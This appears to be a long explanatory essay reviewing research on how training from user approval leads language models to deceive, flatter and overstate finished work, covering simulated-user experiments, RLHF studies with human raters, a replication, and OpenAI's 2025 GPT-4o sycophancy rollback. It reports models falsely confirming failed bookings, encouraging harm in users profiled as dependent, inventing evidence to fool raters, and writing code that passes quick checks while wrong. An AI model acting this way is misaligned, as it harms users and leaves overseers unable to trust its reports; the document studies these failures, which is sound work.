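The experiment's best-known result comes from the therapy environment. The researchers described some users as dependent on the chatbot and had the rater reward encouragement of their harmful habits. For everyone else, the rater rewarded help with stopping. Even when only 2% of users were described as dependent, the model learned to encourage harm for those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. A follow-up where half the users rewarded encouragement showed that the distinguishing trait could be arbitrary, as the model learned to target people who liked red and not those who liked blue.

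The researchers behind *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* suggest in a blog post that the number of such users probably matters more than their share. A model can learn to talk about Paris even if only a tiny part of its training text mentions the city. With a very large user base, 2% of users would provide plenty of examples.

Targeting matters less for bookings because a false confirmation can win approval even from careful users. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll points out that every user is open to this kind of deception, since none of them can check the booking at that moment.

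Coding agents are an intermediate case because users can usually open the work record, and some run the tests themselves. An agent that remembers earlier sessions might learn which users check and overstate its work only to the others. Williams and colleagues didn't test this, but they tested whether a model could identify susceptible users from conversation alone. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with those users and in 20% of conversations with everyone else. An agent that was similarly bad at telling users apart would sometimes overstate its work to users who check, and they could then give it a low rating.

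### Safety data and filtering

The researchers first tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing public safety datasets, in which people had labelled better and worse responses, into every round of training. This did little to reduce it, even when the datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers had expected simple precautions to prevent most of the behaviour.

Filtering the conversations before training worked better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read them and removed those it classified as harmful. In the booking environment, its input included the failed tool call, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Filtering could stop the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the film festival case, it wrote that reading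 subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag such steering as a problem.

The researchers also tried giving the judge a long list of principles, having it grade harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. None was clearly the best. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each behaviour is eliminated. The simulated user still gave errors low ratings, so the best-rated conversations that passed the filter tended to avoid the subject.

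In the earlier worked example, an agent that failed could only make a false claim or admit the failure. The booking assistant changed the subject instead. If a developer removes false "Done" reports from the training data but users still give admissions low ratings, the agent may become vague rather than honest. The developer would also need to reward honest reports of failure more highly.

A developer who relied on standard tests would have missed the change and seen no reason to delay the release. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the trained models. The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes a quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises an essay more when the user says they like it. On all three tests, the booking model's average scores were the same before and after training, to two decimal places. That isn't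 surprising, because the tests don't involve failed tools.

The safety data made the problem harder to detect. In the therapy environment, the model trained with this data scored better than the original model on all three tests, even though it still encouraged harmful behaviour.

### Are the simulated users too credulous?

A sceptic could say that the experimenters built the result into the setup. They wrote the users, told the rater that the user disliked errors, and told the assistant that the user could not see errors. Real users might not mind a plain message saying that the system is down and that they should try again in an hour. They would also discover a false confirmation when they arrived at a restaurant that had no table for them. The simulated conversations end long before that, so the assistant is never penalized for the lie.

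Williams and colleagues agree that a tool that always fails is unrealistic and that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that some real users probably do give feedback of this kind, because they rate too early or know too little about what the chatbot did. In their view, the 2% result shows that a small minority of such users can be enough to produce the behaviour. They also cite an experiment with human raters that found related effects.

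The 2% argument is stronger for the therapy environment than for bookings. A minority of users can shape how the model behaves towards them if it can recognise them, but with bookings, the typical user's reaction matters. That user would probably believe a false confirmation, at least for a while. It is less clear how they would rate an honest message about an error, and the incentive to lie depends heavily on that rating, as in the earlier worked example. The booking experiment assumes that such messages get low ratings, so it can't show that real users would rate them that way.

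When simulated users approved of misbehaviour, a safety-trained model began to misbehave within a few rounds of training, even though its instructions told it not to give ticket details that it hadn't obtained from a successful tool call. This is good evidence for the last step in the causal chain, that the behaviour grows once approval favours it. Ratings given after users discover the truth could change the incentive, but these experiments didn't include any.

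Researchers could make the simulated users depend less on a short prompt. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a simulator to produce a hidden evaluation of the assistant's reply, which can include a rating, the user's private thoughts and whether the assistant followed the instruction. Training on the rating alone gave the best feedback but the least realistic users, while training on all the parts gave the most realistic users and still competitive feedback. Repeating the booking experiment with such a simulator would be a fairer test, particularly of how users rate an admitted error.

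### Learning from users' reactions on the job

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also uses simulated reactions, but to study persuasion. Its models compete for the approval of simulated audiences and have no finished work to misreport.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) uses a setup closer to an agent at work. A small language model, Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, attempts 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt in words. A judge picks the attempts worth learning from, and the model trains overnight to imitate them. Kongsilp completed 127 runs lasting up to a year and compared several judges. One had access to the true outcome, another was the model itself, and a third was a separate small model that was given only the user's request and reaction.

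In WebShop, a simulated online store, users knew whether the agent had bought the right product. The agent started with a score of 13 out of 100 and reached 62 within a week when the judge had access to the true outcome. When the agent judged itself, it averaged 55 after one week but only 27 after two. Training with the reaction reader worked reasonably well when users were blunt, and the agent averaged 40 after two weeks.

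The reader did much worse when users were polite. After a failed purchase, some users warmly thanked the agent for trying and then left, and the reader counted this as approval. In three of five runs, the agent was trained on one to three such reactions on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day. Agents in runs whose scores collapsed rarely bought anything, so they had mostly learned not to finish the task.

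Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of five runs with the new reader scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. These runs learned from only about two attempts a day, and the cause of the decline is unknown.

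The most relevant results come from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees the conversation but not the database where the agent makes changes. In one conversation, the customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, then thanked it and said that was all they needed, although the agent hadn't completed the task. The reader correctly recognised that the customer was satisfied and passed the conversation on for training. Across the experiment, about 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures.

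In airline conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval more often after failed tasks (30%) than after successful ones (6%). One likely reason is that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers don't usually thank it for refusing. In the retail conversations, the reader found approval after 50% of successful tasks and 6% of failed ones.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4% after 30 days of learning from customers' reactions. That drop overstates the effect of bad feedback, because the rate also fell, to 13%, in runs that learned only from true successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% wasn't statistically significant. The gap on airline tasks was much clearer, at 2% against 35%. The smaller model ended at about the same level with either judge.

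These results partly answer the objection about credulous users. Kongsilp didn't design the τ²-bench customer to approve of false confirmations, yet it thanked the agent after many failures it couldn't see. But the customer is a language model, and real customers may be less polite.

The experiment measures only how many tasks the agent completed, so it doesn't show whether overstated completion claims became more common. An agent that imitates failed attempts that customers thanked it for could learn to do worse work, to describe its work misleadingly, or both. Comparing the agent's closing messages with the final state of the database, early and late in each run, would show which of these happened.

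## Experiments with human raters

In the booking experiment, the simulated users rated admitted errors poorly partly because their instructions said they disliked errors. Human raters have no such instructions, and they may notice mistakes that a small language model misses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model better at persuading people that wrong work is right. They trained two small language models with reinforcement learning and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training.

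### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an output. The oracle reward, $R^*$, is true correctness. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic substitute for human judgement. A model can learn to raise $R^{\text{train}}$ without raising $R^*$, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers wanted to know whether outputs that exploit $R^{\text{train}}$ also fool people.

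The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question came with two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A model based on Meta's Llama-2-7B chose an answer and argued for it. The programming task used problems from the APPS benchmark. A model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Both models have about 7 billion parameters.

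The researchers tried two reward models for training on the reading task. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments from an earlier study. The other was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models.

For programming, the researchers didn't have enough ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different raters. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

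After a trial round removed careless candidates and those who blindly agreed with the model, 35 freelancers rated the reading answers and 10 engineering and computer science students rated the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Each group judged both versions' outputs on 250 problems without knowing which version had produced them, and raters earned more money for correct verdicts. They probably checked more carefully than a typical user who presses thumbs-up.

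### Higher approval without better work

Training raised approval in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The table shows the raters' results before and after training. The error rate is the share of all their verdicts that were wrong, and the rater false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they judged to be right.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate | Rater false-positive rate |
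|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance. The false-positive rates include only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different problems.

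The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 90% of the programming raters and for more than 70% of the reading raters in each setting. But with only ten programming raters, the result for that group was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters had to rely on their tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the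 benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the raters wrote.

In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behaviour, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, rewarding correctness did not improve the arguments, which often left raters unsure. A developer choosing between the two kinds of trained model by approval would probably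 have picked the less accurate one.

The programming experiment is the closest to a coding agent's work. Its raters accepted faulty code that passed a quick check, but they weren't given a report claiming that the code was finished or tested. The arguments in the reading task are more like such reports, because they are meant to convince the rater that a result is right. Neither task measured overstated claims of completion.

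### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. They object to the claim that this experiment shows models learning to mislead people under standard RLHF. They don't dispute that training on user feedback can encourage such behavior, and Carroll also worked on the booking experiment.

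The blog post *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* describes a replication of the reading task that used the original code and the Chatbot Arena reward model, but no human raters. It reproduced the main pattern, in which the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The code had cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, roughly a tenth of its usual length. According to GPT-4o, about 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right.

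Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they also had reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to just over 70%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the new model and instructions but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore prevented the model from learning the task, but the older model or its instructions must have contributed to the original decline.

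In a reply included in the post, the original researchers say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argue that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that popular training software often shortens texts. They also say they never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. However, their paper had presented the method as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasted it with experiments that deliberately use flawed rewards, so few readers would have guessed that the reward model couldn't see the passage.

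The replication covers only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Chandna and colleagues found that the code for the programming task shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result.

The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence about RLHF with a well-informed reward model. It is more relevant to partial observation, because a user who rates an agent's report without opening the work record is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the passage. In the original experiment, arguments that scored well with such a reward model also fooled people who could read the passage, though they had only three minutes. No one has tested whether a newer model's arguments would do the same.

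These criticisms affect the programming result less, but its training reward came from two simple tests, not from ratings. Both models were far weaker than current coding agents. A stronger model can more often earn the reward by solving the problem, so it has fewer failures to disguise, but it may also disguise them better.

### Agreement with the user

Other studies examine which features of a response raters reward. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the human choice:

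$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if neither does, $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in scores broken down into features. It predicted 71.3% of choices in data not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

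Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful responses. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and a response with a 56% chance of winning leads by only 0.24 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. A small lead can still matter if the model can exploit it in every response.

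Sharma and colleagues also compared truthful corrections with persuasive answers that confirmed a user's mistake. People usually preferred the correction, but sometimes chose the persuasive answer. Wen and colleagues point out that the study used answers from a model instructed to deceive, so it measured how well people resist deliberate persuasion.

A newer analysis of three preference datasets, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found a weaker pattern. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often came from cases where agreement was appropriate, and rewarding agreement with a correct user doesn't teach the model to flatter.

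Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini for live conversations about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. In a separate test, where a user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the version with accuracy instructions ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, and the version without them did so 59.6% of the time.

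Two versions told to be more agreeable didn't get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. The more extreme of the two ended with the right answer only 8.7% of the time. Users may therefore give lower ratings for disagreement but not higher ratings for more flattery. But the policy questions had no correct answers, and the instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so the study doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers.

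These results apply only loosely to completion claims. A false "Done" tells users what they hope to hear, which may be unrelated to their opinions. In the booking experiment, training on political flattery didn't raise ratings on bookings.

### Assertiveness and expressions of doubt

Confidence is more relevant than agreement to agents' reports. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models respond either cautiously or assertively, then collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 responses. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality and another looked for errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

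Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Yet the crowdworkers thought the cautious responses contained more errors, because the doubtful wording made them seem less accurate.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). Sounding assertive may raise ratings, or better answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got similar quality scores. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that training on human preferences increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways too.

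*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) distinguishes between adding expressions of certainty and leaving out expressions of doubt. In the human preference data, phrases that added certainty were slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), but raters did penalise expressions of doubt. A reward model's penalties were much larger, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the model would predict that raters prefer a plain statement to a hedged one more than 99% of the time.

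More recent reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. Their accuracy in identifying the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained an expression of doubt. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that confident claims of success also systematically misled language models used as judges.

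Overstated completion claims are usually plain statements, such as "All tests pass," with no words expressing certainty or doubt. These findings suggest that raters would score that claim higher than "I think the tests pass." An honest report can also be a plain statement, such as "I ran the tests for one file and did not test the other two." The penalty for hedging doesn't show how raters would react to that report, because they might dislike the unfinished work.

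### Admitted failure

The closest evidence on admitted failure is from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 599 participants each saw 18 general-knowledge questions with an AI system's responses. Some responses were correct and others were wrong. In four of the five groups, a few responses were only a statement that the AI was unable to answer, sometimes with a reason.

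Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals. The reported figures imply an average of about 3.0 out of 5 for wrong answers, while unexplained refusals scored just over 1.2. Participants also rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they didn't prefer wrong answers to refusals simply because they were fooled.

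When the system refused only two questions, citing missing or conflicting information as the reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. A system that never refused got half its answers wrong but still had an average satisfaction rating of 3.38, slightly higher than the 3.21 for the system that explained its two refusals.

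Refusals had no significant effect on how participants rated the system as a whole at the end. A thumbs-up button beside each response might therefore penalise every admission of failure, while a satisfaction question at the end of a session might not. The study didn't involve agents, though, and a refusal gives the user nothing to work with. The invoicing programmer would still have had a partly tested fix, so an honest report might have earned a much better rating than "I'm unable to answer."

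Evidence on how raters judge refusals is mixed. In an earlier part of their study, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered overall quality scores more than any other error they measured, and far more than a factual mistake did. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), by contrast, found that refusal did little to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. The difference may depend on what people had asked for, since raters may welcome the refusal of a harmful request.

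In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people independently rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers from τ²-bench. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Given one successful and one failed conversation, the raters would score the successful one higher only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Ratings of clarity and helpfulness predicted success no better. One conversation that stopped mid-task scored 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating for any agent the researchers had deliberately impaired.

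This supports the second condition in the causal chain, because the raters' approval didn't depend on whether the work had succeeded. It doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim, because the failed conversations differed from the successful ones in many other ways.

People resent confident errors once they discover them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, classified 237 of them (3.6%) as cases where an agent expressed too much certainty. Another 33 involved agents that judged their own output too favourably. One user wrote that a confident wrong answer was worse than none, the opposite of what Nahar and colleagues' participants indicated with their ratings. But the complaints come from people who had found the error, so they can't show how users rate an agent's report before checking it.

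### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have asked developers to rate an honest report of partly finished work against an overstated report of the same work. The evidence for the third condition in the causal chain therefore still comes from simulated users and from human studies of other kinds of response.

Researchers could take a partly finished coding job, write one report that says what remains undone and another that says everything works, and show each developer one of them at random. Some developers would also get the work record and enough time to run the code. The measured acceptance rates would replace the invented figures in the earlier worked example. Researchers could then ask the same developers for a second rating after they had used the code, to see how far their ratings changed. Researchers have already tried this method with human raters on other tasks.

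This comparison would be harder to make with existing projects. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by coding agents and found that only 406, or 1.7%, had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. Not all such mismatches are overstatements, and pull requests with misleading descriptions may also contain worse code. Their acceptance rates would reflect both problems unless researchers kept the code the same and changed only the description.

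## OpenAI's account of the April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to help train an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. Unlike raters in a study, who know they are there to judge, these users gave ratings while doing something else. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then explained in some detail how it had trained, tested and approved the update.

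### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. One user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions a more worrying exchange, in which a user pretended to have paranoid delusions and ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust.

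By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer post on 2 May described the training and the decision to launch.

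### How a useful signal can tip the balance

The reward signals that OpenAI combines in training cover whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to ChatGPT's memory, among other things.

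Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid answer, a flattering one or a muddled one that misses the question. The primary signal ranks the candid answer first. Users prefer the flattering answer but strongly dislike the muddled one, so their ratings contain useful information. The last three columns give the total reward for different weights.

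| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Primary only | 70% primary, 30% thumbs | 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Muddled | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the candid answer leads the flattering one by

$$0.2(1-w) - 0.3w = 0.2 - 0.5w.$$

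The flattering answer scores highest once $w$ exceeds 0.4, but the candid answer's lead over the muddled one also grows, from 0.30 to 0.40, as $w$ rises from 0 to 0.5. A developer who checked only whether the new signal reduced bad answers would therefore see an improvement. This fits OpenAI's remark that the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A change unrelated to flattery can also help put the flattering answer ahead. With weights of 70% and 30%, the candid answer still leads by 0.05. If the developer then adds a third signal that scores both answers equally, and takes its 30% weight entirely from the primary signal, the flattering answer leads by 0.01. Neither addition would have put it ahead alone. OpenAI may have meant something like this when it said that the changes did harm only in combination, but it hasn't published the figures to confirm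 this.

### Why OpenAI launched it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, checked its safety and then tried it on a small number of users in A/B tests. For the April update, the automated tests and A/B tests generally looked good, but some of the staff who talked to the model thought it felt slightly off.

No test in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made that research part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

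OpenAI had to choose between its quantitative results and its testers' impressions. It launched the update because the users who tried the model liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Employees described the selection in more detail to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Engineers made many versions of the update, and intelligence and safety tests narrowed them to a handful. In the A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return the next day after using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations.

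The two accounts differ on how explicit this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company knew roughly what was wrong and still gave more weight to the users' reactions.

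OpenAI used user approval both as a reward in training and as a measure in its A/B tests, which look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups was therefore likely to do well in the tests whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering. Dropping the thumbs signal from training wouldn't have solved this, because a flattering version could still have won the A/B test.

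### What the episode can establish

The evidence that user approval influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the update is much stronger than the evidence that training on the thumbs signal made the model more flattering. OpenAI knows why it launched the update, and its explanation is more believable because it reflects badly on the company. Its explanation of the training is an early assessment of several changes made together. OpenAI has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would be needed to isolate the signal's effect on how often the model flatters people.

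Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In a question-and-answer session that VentureBeat covered, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also said it was a mistake to overweight short-term signals such as thumbs-up. These statements show what people at OpenAI believed, but they don't include measurements.

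OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the restored version, released in late March. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic.

It is unclear whether the April update was the first to use thumbs ratings in training. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who understood it to be the first with an additional reward based on thumbs data and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. But in its 29 April post, OpenAI mentions thumbs feedback as one way it teaches its models to apply its rules, and does not describe this as new. Earlier models may have learned from the same ratings in some other form.

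OpenAI later traced a different habit to its source much more convincingly. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Researchers compared the rewards for outputs written for the same task during training, with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with those words.

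The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had rewarded it. As mentions of goblins rose under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suspects that training later models on earlier models' outputs helped spread the habit. The company had already begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, when it found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

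A similar audit could show whether a thumbs-based reward favours overstated reports. Researchers would collect several reports of the same coding task, mark those with completion claims that the work record didn't support, and compare their rewards with those of accurate reports. This would take fewer resources than training two models, but it wouldn't show how far training had changed the model.

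### From flattery to completion claims

The April episode concerned praise and agreement, and OpenAI's posts about it don't discuss reports of finished work. But users often give a thumbs-up to both flattery and reports of finished work before checking anything. If OpenAI's process let through flattery that its own staff had noticed, it might also let through a false claim that all tests pass.

False completion claims may also be harder to notice than flattery. Users recognised the flattery by reading it and could post screenshots that anyone would understand, but a screenshot of "Fixed. All tests pass." looks the same whether or not the tests passed. In a comment quoted by VentureBeat, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant, and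 that more skilful sycophancy would be harder to detect.

The best argument against applying the lesson to completion claims is that users can check them. A programmer who runs the remaining tests will find out that the report was wrong, and may press thumbs-down. Users rarely discover that flattery was false. Someone who hears that their poem is brilliant may never receive evidence to the contrary, and may not want any. Developers of coding agents can also run tests themselves, but they have no such test for the quality of a poem. The booking experiment also suggests that flattery and overstated completion claims can develop separately.

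How much this protects against overstatement depends on which response gets the thumbs-down. In the invoicing example, the programmer found the error two days later and would probably have opened a new session to ask the agent to fix the wrong total. If they were annoyed enough to leave a rating, they might have rated the new response rather than going back to "Fixed. All tests pass." The false report would then keep its approval, and the new response, perhaps an honest one, would receive the penalty. A developer could correct this by linking the sessions, but not by simply counting thumbs per response.

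Usage data could be even more misleading. HH did well partly because users were more likely to return the next day. A programmer who returns to repair unfinished work also counts as a returning user. If people gave up on an unreliable agent, its return rate would fall, but a short A/B test could end before that happened.

The April episode can't show how often users check an agent's work, or how often their later reactions reach the right response.

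### The promised changes

In its first post, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. For a coding agent, that would bring the signal closer to a hindsight rating, since more users would have tried the work before judging it. How much this helps depends on how a company measures satisfaction, because a user who never discovers an error may stay satisfied for a long time.

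The post of 2 May made more specific commitments. OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing by its staff
- improve its automated tests and A/B experiments
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch
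- announce smaller updates too, with their known limitations.

The commitment on deception is the most relevant to claims of completed work. Under the new process, evidence that a model misreported its work could stop a release, whereas before it would mainly have helped OpenAI track its progress. But OpenAI didn't set a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much misreporting would be enough.

### Feedback and sycophancy tests since then

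In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. That wording does not make clear whether OpenAI still used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, perhaps with a lower weight.

User preferences still entered training in some form. GPT-5, released the same month, combined several models with a router that decides which model answers each request. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the release, states that OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models, how often they prefer responses, and measured correctness. If users preferred one model partly because it overstated its work, the router could learn to choose that model more often, although training on correctness would work against this.

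The card also says that OpenAI trained against sycophancy directly, by scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. In the business-plan example, suppose such a signal gave the candid answer 1 and the flattering answer 0, with a weight of 10%, and the other two signals shared the rest equally. The candid answer would score higher again, by 0.685 to 0.63, without any change in what users liked.

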